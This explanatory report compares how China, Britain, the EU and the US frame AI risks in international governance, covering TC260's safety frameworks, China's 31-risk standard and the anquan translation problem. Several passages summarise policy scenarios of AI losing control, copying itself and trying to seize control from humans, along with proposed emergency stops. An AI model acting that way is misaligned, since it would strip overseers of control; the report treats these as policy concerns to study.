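# Who writes global AI safety rules: China in international AI governance and the dispute over which risks count

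## What is an international AI safety rule, and who takes part in writing it?

International AI safety rules are agreements between governments, or between bodies in which governments have a say, about what makes artificial intelligence dangerous and what states and companies should do about it. Most are only a few years old, most are not binding, and governments do not always use the same name for the subject. In September 2026 the United States and China announced the same new series of talks in separate texts. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese government's English text, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

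President Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, so the new label can cause confusion. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, but kept its own. Two governments can hold talks while using different terms, but a rule is harder because somebody has to write one text that both will accept.

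### Four kinds of text

A political declaration is a statement that leaders or ministers endorse at a meeting. Officials of the host government usually write the draft, the other delegations negotiate over it before the meeting, and each government adopts it by signing. It creates no legal duty. A state that ignores it faces embarrassment at most, and a state that dislikes the draft can decline to sign. Because the host usually writes the draft, it matters which country hosts. China hosted the leaders of APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, are due to meet in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

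A resolution of the UN General Assembly starts with one or more governments, which write a draft and look for co-sponsors. After informal negotiations, the draft goes to one of the Assembly's committees or straight to the full Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The United States led the March 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The Assembly adopted it without a vote, but such agreement is not guaranteed. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, though the count deserves some caution because it comes from a small trade site. On those figures, another 57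 members abstained or were absent. After a committee vote, the full Assembly still has to make its own decision.

These resolutions are recommendations. The UN Charter gives the Assembly no power to tell states how to regulate AI, so a government that ignores a resolution breaks no law. But the Assembly can set up its own bodies. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI, to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The panel's 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026.

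A treaty is binding, but only on the states that ratify it, and only after enough of them have done so for it to enter into force. Delegations negotiate the text, a conference adopts it, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it under its own constitution. The consequences of a breach vary by treaty. Some treaties have a court or a duty to report, and others leave the remaining parties to complain or withdraw. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. A founding agreement is a treaty that sets up an organisation, such as the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries signed up to at its launch in July 2026. A founding agreement settles matters such as membership and votes, and it need not contain any rules about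 AI.

Governments are wary of treaties because they are binding. For more than a decade, governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without human control. The latest round, under a UN weapons convention with 128 member states, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains that nearly 100 states wanted a binding text quickly, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that any member can block a proposal because the convention works by consensus. The members settled for two more years of work on a possible accord and left open whether it would be binding.

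A technical standard is an agreed specification or test procedure, such as one for labelling synthetic images or measuring whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Engineers and officials, many of them employed by companies, write it in committee. At ISO and IEC, two linked standards organisations in Geneva, each country's national standards body then votes on it. Using the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, in which case a firm that ignores it can lose the sale or the whole market.

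Within a single country, voluntary guidance can quickly become binding. In September 2024 TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released an AI safety framework with no legal force. Four months later it had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer (2025), who describe this process in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to the framework's second edition.

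If "rule" means something that every state must obey, there was no international AI safety rule as of early December 2026. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but only for those who do business in the EU or whose systems' results are used there. The Council of Europe's treaty binds only its parties. UN General Assembly resolutions are addressed to every state but aren't binding. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes the result of the weapons talks as "the latest failure to set guardrails for artificial intelligence". Older treaties, such as the ban on biological weapons, still apply when a state uses AI to break them, though they weren't written with AI in mind. A worldwide rule doesn't look close either. At the APEC meeting in November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects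 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Who has a seat

What a government can get written down depends a good deal on which meetings it can attend.

| Forum | Who belongs | What it produces | China's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (since 2023) | Governments that the host invites | Political declarations | Takes part; signs some texts and not others |
| United Nations | All 193 member states | Resolutions, treaties, expert reports | Member, with a permanent Security Council seat |
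| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Political declarations | Member |
| APEC | 21 economies around the Pacific | Political declarations | Member; host in 2026 |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and later entrants | Political declarations | Founding member |
| OECD | Mostly rich market democracies | Non-binding recommendations, including its AI Principles | Not a member |
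| G7 | United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, with the EU | Political declarations; a voluntary code for AI developers | Not a member |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; other states may join its AI treaty | Treaties | Not a member |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Technical standards | Member, through its standards body |
| ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | Nearly all states, with companies taking part | Technical standards | Member |
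| WAICO | 29 signatories at its launch | A founding agreement; cooperation on AI development | Founder and host |

China is outside three of the eleven. The members of those three see themselves as a community of democracies, or something close to one, which helps explain why the Chinese government prefers the UN, where every country has a seat. After the September announcement, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether talks with Washington meant a change of policy. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*. This preference serves China's interests, just as resisting global rules serves those of the United States, whose companies have the most to lose from them.

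The argument for the UN can be convenient and still be right, though. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South (developing countries), belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. That count predates WAICO and the UN's Global Dialogue, which are both open to these countries. Membership also helps a government less if it has no specialists to send.

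There has been one attempt to measure whether the guest list goes together with the agenda. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, took fifteen AI texts and institutions and scored how strongly each stresses certain principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each principle. They then combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

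The result can range from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the Council of Europe's treaty −1.5, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, and the BRICS statement on AI +2. The bodies that choose members by shared values were the ones that leaned towards rights and safety.

That fits the table, but the result depends partly on the formula, which subtracts safety from sovereignty and development, as if a government had to give up one to get the others. A text with strong language on all three therefore lands near the middle. Chinese texts often do cover all three. The official principles of China's 2025 action plan on AI governance include respect for sovereignty, a development orientation, and "safety and controllability". The authors, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also chose the fifteen cases themselves and left out the G20, APEC, ISO, IEC and the ITU. Their scores are a reasonable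 sketch of what each body puts first on paper, but they can't show what a government means by "safety".

### One harm, three files

A risk framing is an account of which harms from AI matter most, who causes them and who should act. Governments can agree on a list of dangers and still frame them differently, because they rank the dangers differently or blame different actors for them. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg describes this as the central difficulty of the UN's discussions: governments agree that AI carries risks, but their views of those risks "diverge sharply", above all between rich and poor countries.

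Suppose that three days before an election, someone uses a chatbot to write a false news report that a candidate has been arrested. By evening, a million people have read it.

A lawyer who treats false news about a candidate as a rights issue sees harm to the candidate's reputation and to the deceived voters. She will want courts to handle the matter and hold the company responsible for its product. She will also worry that a state with the power to delete false news could delete true news as well.

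An official who treats an AI-written rumour as a public order problem worries that it could bring crowds onto the street. He blames both whoever spread it and the company whose model wrote it, and he would rather test and filter the model before its public release. Chinese regulation takes this approach. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, developers in China must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and work to a standard that lists 31 main risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values" such as "undermining national unity and social stability".

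An intelligence officer treats the case as a matter of election security and wants to know who was behind it. If a foreign government planted the story, it was an attack on the state, and the response may be sanctions or exposure. If a bored student planted it, she may lose interest, even though voters read the same words.

Most governments use more than one of these categories. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists systems meant to sway votes among its high-risk uses, under justice and democratic processes, while European security services watch for foreign disinformation. All three of the people above could sign a statement against AI-generated disinformation, but they would have trouble agreeing on who decides what is false.

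### *Anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and "security" means protection from adversaries and disorder. Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. So when a Chinese document uses *rengong zhineng anquan*, literally "artificial intelligence *anquan*", a translator has to pick an English word, and the choice affects which kind of danger readers think of.

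Chinese has a single word for "safety" and "security", and some translators use both English words for it. In December 2024, a group of Chinese AI companies published a pledge in Chinese and English, and the English version uses "AI safety and security". That translation is accurate, if clumsy, but it doesn't show which meaning the signatories had in mind. The China Media Project argues that political security comes first in practice. Other specialists think the term has begun to include the catastrophic risks that worry Western researchers.

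News reports seldom have space for both "safety" and "security". When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called for joint work against the dangers of AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he warned of "safety risks". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which quotes the state news agency Xinhua on what seems to be the same remark, uses "security risks". An English reader would associate "safety risks" with a malfunctioning model and "security risks" with spies or hackers, but Xi may well have meant all of these.

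## Which AI risks does the Chinese state name, and in what order?

The order in which the Chinese state names AI risks depends on its audience. Diplomats writing for foreign governments put sovereignty and equal access to AI near the top, while regulators writing for companies at home put illegal political content first. Both also name loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can stop it. They usually place it low on the list, though it has been moving up.

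### Texts for foreign governments

Xi announced China's first general statement on global AI rules in October 2023, at a forum for partners in the Belt and Road programme of overseas infrastructure. Within a week, China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General with a covering letter, the UN document *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes eleven proposals. The first calls for AI that increases human wellbeing "on the premise of ensuring social security", meaning the security of society. Next, on sovereignty, the ministry opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation" and interfering in other countries' internal affairs and social order. It then addresses the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and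 asks the major powers to be careful with military AI.

The fourth proposal, on access, is that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and that developers should share the technology on open-source terms. The ministry objects to "exclusive groups" that keep others from developing AI, and to countries that disrupt the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The ministry names no country, but the United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips that same week.

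Human control first appears in the fifth proposal, which lists it among the things developers should ensure, along with making their systems easier to explain and trace. Privacy, discrimination and ethics follow. The text ends by calling for developing countries to have a larger say and for talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

A risk's place in a list is weak evidence of its priority, but the level of detail suggests the same ranking. The ministry describes quite precisely how one state might use AI against another, without saying how an AI system might escape human control.

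The next big statement came in July 2025 and is mostly about development. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". The first four of its thirteen points concern shared opportunities, innovation, the use of AI in industry, and digital infrastructure. The next five cover an open innovation ecosystem, data supply, energy and the environment, standards, and AI in public services. The tenth point is safety governance, and it proposes risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats. The last three concern diplomacy: the UN's Global Digital Compact, capacity-building for poorer countries, and governance open to many participants.

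Safety ranked higher a year later. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the speech that opened WAIC on 17 July, Xi (2026) made four "observations". The first covered openness and growth, and the second covered risk. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". Near the end he also called for better measures "to forestall loss of control".

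In the same paragraph where he discussed human control, Xi called on countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. That is an objection to technology restrictions, although he didn't mention chips. He also praised open source and warned of "new historical injustice" if poorer countries are left without AI. He offered them 5,000 training places over five years and the use of a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

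Xi Jinping used the words "loss of control" about AI in July 2026. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, called this his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. In January he had raised it for future technologies in general. Chinese officials were already familiar with the idea. The foreign ministry had asked for human control in 2023, and the standards committee TC260 had described machines seizing power in 2024.

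Xi's meaning is less certain. Arcesati points out that "controllable", a common term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She sees a hint of a more technical concern in Xi's mention of "inherent and secondary risks", since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. But an essay published the day before in the party's main theoretical journal used human control in a broader sense than keeping AI systems under control, one that included preserving people's own judgement and power in an age of AI.

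In the same DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the timing to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged behind, officials could treat the safety of the most powerful models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, she argues, China needs to look like a responsible leader to the countries it wants as customers. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Even if it is opportunistic, other governments can now quote Xi's words to Chinese negotiators.

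### How the safety framework sorts risks

The diplomatic texts are short and general. The best source for a detailed list is TC260's non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose first version, published in September 2024, contains 26 risks. Half are "inherent", meaning that they come from the technology, and half arise from how people use it.

| Origin of the risk | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
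| Inherent: models and algorithms | 6 | Unexplainable results, bias, invented facts |
| Inherent: data | 4 | Illegal collection, poisoned training data, leaks |
| Inherent: systems | 3 | Backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure, foreign export restrictions |
| Use: cyberspace | 5 | Illegal or false content, faked identity checks, cyberattacks |
| Use: real world | 3 | Failures in finance or transport, crime, weapons of mass destruction |
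| Use: cognition | 2 | "Information cocoons", "cognitive warfare" |
| Use: ethics | 3 | Discrimination, upheaval in work and family life, loss of control |

Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks. The drafters imagine an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to "seize control from humans". They sorted the risks by origin and didn't rank them, so listing loss of control last doesn't mean they thought it least important.

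TC260 pairs each risk with technical countermeasures, which are more concrete for weapons of mass destruction than for loss of control. To address the weapons risk, it says developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of the training material, and providers should be able to trace what customers use a system for. The only technical measure for loss of control is that AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields should have emergency controls. These would help if the software running a power grid failed, but they wouldn't do much about a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers.

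Among supply chain risks, the committee lists hidden backdoors, attacks on data centres, and the danger that "certain countries" use export restrictions to create "development obstacles" and cut off chips, software and tools. Its proposed remedies include more suppliers, jointly developed chips and open-source technology. But in the same framework it tells firms that offer AI models abroad to comply with export control requirements, so it doesn't object to export controls as such.

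### What the second version added

TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, the preface attributes the quick revision to breakthroughs "beyond expectation". The most notable were models that reason step by step and small, efficient open models that almost anyone can run.

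The new version has a third category, "derivative" risks, for the effects of widespread AI on society and the environment. It also has five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from the European standards bodies' expert in China, says the grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale.

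**CBRN misuse.** Version 1.0 already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it didn't mention radiological ones. The second version adds an explanation of how this could happen. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems can also look up documents while they answer (retrieval-augmented generation), and extremists could use both sources to learn what they need. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models pick up such dual-use knowledge in modern training. The remedy they quote, keeping sensitive data out of training, was already in version 1.0, and it's only a partial answer if a system can look the material up afterwards.

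Version 1.0 had a vague line about changing views of employment. Version 2.0, as quoted by Jiang, says more bluntly that as capital, technology and data gain in importance, "the value of labor is weakened" and demand for traditional labour falls markedly. This is frank, given that the government is promoting AI throughout the economy. The derivative risks also include the electricity, land and water that data centres use. Elsewhere the drafters worry about people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots and about the loss of independent learning and research.

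**Open-source models.** A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't take them back. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-source models. A flaw in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own. The proposed remedy amounts to more assessment of such flaws, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

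Open source is an awkward subject for Beijing because it is also China's answer to foreign restrictions and its main offer to poorer countries. Ten months after version 2.0, Xi was still encouraging open source. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, argues in the DigiChina forum that popular open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. But she expects stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release, since the models become more dangerous as they become more capable.

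**Loss of control.** Version 2.0 says that a sudden "leap" in machine intelligence cannot be ruled out and repeats most of the earlier scenario of self-copying, self-aware AI. The remedies changed more. A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first, with people keeping the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, Version 2.0 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", as quoted by Sheehan and Singer. A stop button is better than general advice about emergencies, but it works only if someone notices the problem in time and the system isn't already running elsewhere.

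### The standard with 31 risks

Another TC260 text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), affects Chinese companies more immediately. It came out on 25 April 2025, took effect on 1 November, and covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. As the China Media Project explains, a company can't legally launch a model in China until it has filed the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and met the regulator's standards.

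The bank of at least 2,000 test questions is part of this procedure. The questions must cover every language and every type of output the service offers, such as text or images, and the company must update them at least once a month. The rules also cover training data. In the October 2023 draft of an earlier version, any single source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content went on a blacklist, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

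TC260 based the standard on a technical document of February 2024, which sorts the 31 risks into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values"
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health
- five commercial wrongs, such as breaches of copyright and trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation
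- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable answers, in services where accuracy matters

Judging by the headings alone, about twenty of the 31 risks would be familiar to a safety team at a Western AI company. Such a team would test for racist output, leaked personal data, advice that harms a user's health and terrorist propaganda, which falls in the group on socialist values. It wouldn't test for subversion of the socialist system, damage to the national image or separatism.

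That count probably overstates the agreement, because the same heading can cover very different questions. The China Media Project examined sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped write. In those questions, academic research or a public artwork could be a violation under "terrorism and extremism", advocacy of human rights could threaten state power, and unfavourable foreign opinion of China could endanger national security.

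The list also leaves out much of what worries Western developers of the most capable AI models. None of the 31 items covers a model that deceives its operators or helps someone make a biological weapon. Elsewhere in the 2024 document, the drafters asked providers to watch for such dangers, but they didn't require the question bank to cover them.

China's existing rules on online content help to explain the choice. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* notes that the list in a draft of the standard "generally" matches those rules, sometimes with more detail. The committee had largely extended the rules for websites to chatbots. Such rules deal with what a system writes and are of little use for systems that take actions.

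The ambiguity of *anquan* affects this standard too. Its Chinese drafters used "security" in the English title of a draft, but the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, mostly uses "safety". CSET explains that the drafters are concerned mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate sabotage. That focus makes sense for a text about what a company's own chatbot might produce. But if an answer about Taiwan counts as an accident, "safety" covers much more here than most English readers would expect.

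### Four strands

Most of the dangers in these texts fall into four groups, which differ in who causes the harm and who is supposed to prevent it.

| Strand | A typical phrase | Who or what causes the harm | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and social stability | "ideological security" (TC260) | Users, companies, hostile foreign states | Filters, tests before release, labels on AI content |
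| Loss of control and misuse | "always under human control" (Xi) | The AI system itself, terrorists, criminals | Human decisions at critical stages, emergency stops, limits on training data |
| Unequal access to AI | "new historical injustice" (Xi) | A widening gap between rich and poor countries | Training, infrastructure, open-source models |
| Foreign technology restrictions | "unilateral coercive measures" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | Governments that restrict exports | An end to the restrictions, more suppliers, domestic chips |

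It is debatable whether foreign restrictions belong on a list of AI risks. A hospital that relies on an AI system does have a safety problem if it can no longer get chips or software updates. But export restrictions mostly slow a country down, as intended, and an American official would say they exist to prevent the danger of a rival's army having advanced AI. TC260 treats this political dispute as a technical fault by listing the restrictions alongside backdoors and poisoned data.

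Unequal access is more plausibly a common concern, because it affects many countries outside the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. But China isn't a typical victim. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan notes that China's claim to belong to the developing world is harder to maintain as its economic power grows. She adds that its offers probably still matter to the majority of governments, which have no leading AI companies of their own.

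### Development and security

Chinese officials seldom mention AI risks without mentioning development. The foreign ministry's Initiative and the first safety framework both call for "equal emphasis on development and security". In his speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, describes a "development flywheel" in which innovation leads to new uses and these lead to more innovation. It says that industry needs a "safety core" built into it.

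The pairing of development and security is older than the current interest in AI. In 2014 Xi set out a national security doctrine in which development is the foundation of security and security is a condition for development. On this view, a country that falls behind in an important technology becomes poorer, more dependent on others and easier to threaten.

The Initiative, the first framework and Xi's speech all assume, without saying so outright, that failing to develop AI is itself a risk. Without that assumption, it is hard to explain why "development obstacles" appear on a list of safety risks, or why Xi regards a lack of access to AI as an injustice to be prevented in advance. The idea has some merit, because a country without AI may have worse medical diagnosis and weaker defences against cyberattacks, and people can die as a result of either. But the same argument can be used against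 almost any precaution, since most slow development at least a little.

The texts include no rule for resolving such conflicts. In the first framework, the principle "prioritize the innovative development of AI" comes directly before one that makes preventing risks the "starting point and ultimate goal". A company deciding whether to release a model now or test it for longer could find support for either choice. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing currently gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in its words and in practice.

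### Whose safety?

Critics such as Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project, say that the framing protects the Communist Party before anyone else. He notes that the regulator behind the standards is under the party's propaganda department. He adds that some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include governments using AI to control information and shape opinion. If so, a system that passes the Chinese test may contribute to a danger that Western researchers want to prevent.

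Chinese scholars answer that the agenda is wider. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in a commentary for the regulator's website that version 2.0 goes beyond "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" to cover social structures, science and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, argues that China is moving closer to international practice. His example is the labelling of AI-generated content, where he sees the same approach in the United States and the European Union. On political content, Chinese officials can appeal to sovereignty. The Initiative calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which would let each government decide what its chatbots may say.

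Wang and Hong are right that the Chinese list includes more than a censor would need. A party that wanted only to suppress dissent would have no reason to write about self-copying machines or falling demand for labour. But their answer doesn't address the main criticism, which is about priorities. Wang himself lists the things to protect as national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, in that order. The binding rules reflect similar priorities. Sheehan and Singer find that the main motive for these rules so far has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, while the new material on weapons and loss of control is in a non-binding framework.

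The party's self-interest can also favour safety. A government that wants to control everything important has good reason to fear a machine it can't control, and Sheehan and Singer list such a machine among the party's fears. A foreign government could share this fear, and even work with China to reduce the risk, without accepting the Chinese rules on what a chatbot may say about Taiwan.

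## Which AI risks do the United States, Britain and the European Union name?

Western governments name different AI risks. In 2023 Britain focused on the most capable models, and worried about criminals misusing them and people losing control of them. The European Union focuses on risks to people's rights and product safety. Since January 2025 the United States has treated AI mainly as a race to win, and a rival with better AI as the main danger.

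### Britain: from safety to security

Britain made frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a subject of diplomacy. In November 2023 it hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched an AI Safety Institute to test such models. Ministers asked the institute to cover risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

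On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and says it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

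Kyle said in the release that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth's description fits the institute's tests for weapons and hacking skills, but not its 2023 remit, which included bias.

The press release doesn't mention loss of control, but ten days later a minister told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister was citing an international scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On the same day, Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, explained the new name to a parliamentary committee using the same examples of weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its subject as "the risks posed by advanced AI", which could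 include almost any AI risk.

In Chinese, where both words are *anquan*, the change of name would barely show.

### The European Union: rights and products

EU lawmakers modelled the AI Act of 2024 on the EU's product safety laws, which require a CE mark on products such as toys and lifts. For most AI systems, the Act sets stricter rules for uses that could do more harm.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
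|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, exploiting a person's age or disability | Ban |
| High risk | Hiring, credit, exams, border control, medical devices | Checks before sale, records, human oversight |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that it is AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, most video games | No new duties |

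Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a firm that sells software for sorting job applications will have to look for ways the software could harm applicants, check the training data for bias, keep records and let the employer overrule the result. Only then may it declare that the product conforms and sell it. Lawmakers had in mind applicants who lose a job for a bad reason and never learn why, which can happen without malicious intent or advanced software.

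The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, but lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Under these rules, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Its developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025 independent experts finished a voluntary code that explains how to comply. They named four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

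The EU also has an agenda for frontier AI, within a law first drafted to address other concerns. In *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, a doctoral thesis on documents up to 2024, Du (2025) calls the European approach "rights-based", the American one "market-driven" and the Chinese one "state-centric". The European label is accurate but incomplete, because it leaves out the product law and the four systemic risks.

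The EU, Britain and the United States, then under President Biden, signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024. Its parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design until its retirement. They must apply this to public authorities and to companies acting on the authorities' behalf, but have more freedom in how they deal with other companies.

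Both European texts largely leave out national security, the subject that the United States now puts first. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, doesn't cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and the treaty's parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The EU has a legal reason for its exemption, since its member states have kept responsibility for national security.

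### The United States: dominance and adversaries

Biden's policy had combined all of these concerns. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and also dealt with civil rights, workers and privacy. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as Rubin, Damle and colleagues explain in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025).

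In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the Biden-era American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked it to examine foreign models and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. Britain had made a smaller change to its own institute's name, replacing "safety" with "security".

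*America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, begins with "a race to achieve global dominance" and has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. It isn't formally binding, as Rubin and colleagues note, but it sets out for departments what the president wants, including the removal of misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's guide to managing AI risks.

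The White House still expected the most powerful models to pose new national security risks "in the near future", through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It wanted CAISI to test for these risks partly because American models are ahead, and adversaries will soon have models with the same abilities. The plan also includes research on how to understand and control AI systems, but lists it under innovation.

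America's AI Action Plan has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". In it the White House complains that too many efforts by the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and others have called for "burdensome regulations" or for vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas" that don't fit American values. It says Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance have influenced other efforts. It wants American diplomats to argue for innovation and American values, and to "counter authoritarian influence".

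Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* reads the passage as a complaint about regulation more than about Chinese influence. That seems right, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7 and so can hardly be the main reason for American unhappiness with those bodies. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes the aim of countering China but regrets that the White House describes partners mostly as customers or obstacles. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) also makes this criticism in its title, and adds that open Chinese models appeal to countries that don't want to depend on an American provider.

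Seven months later, at the India AI Impact Summit, the American delegation went further and rejected global governance of AI outright for the sake of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The White House uses the word "sovereignty" while selling American technology, whereas Chinese diplomats use it to mean that other states shouldn't interfere.

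The Trump administration also treats some AI-generated content as a risk. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to keep the federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order is much weaker than the Chinese rules, which restrict what companies may release, because it limits only what the government uses. It still requires officials who object to censorship to decide which answers are ideological.

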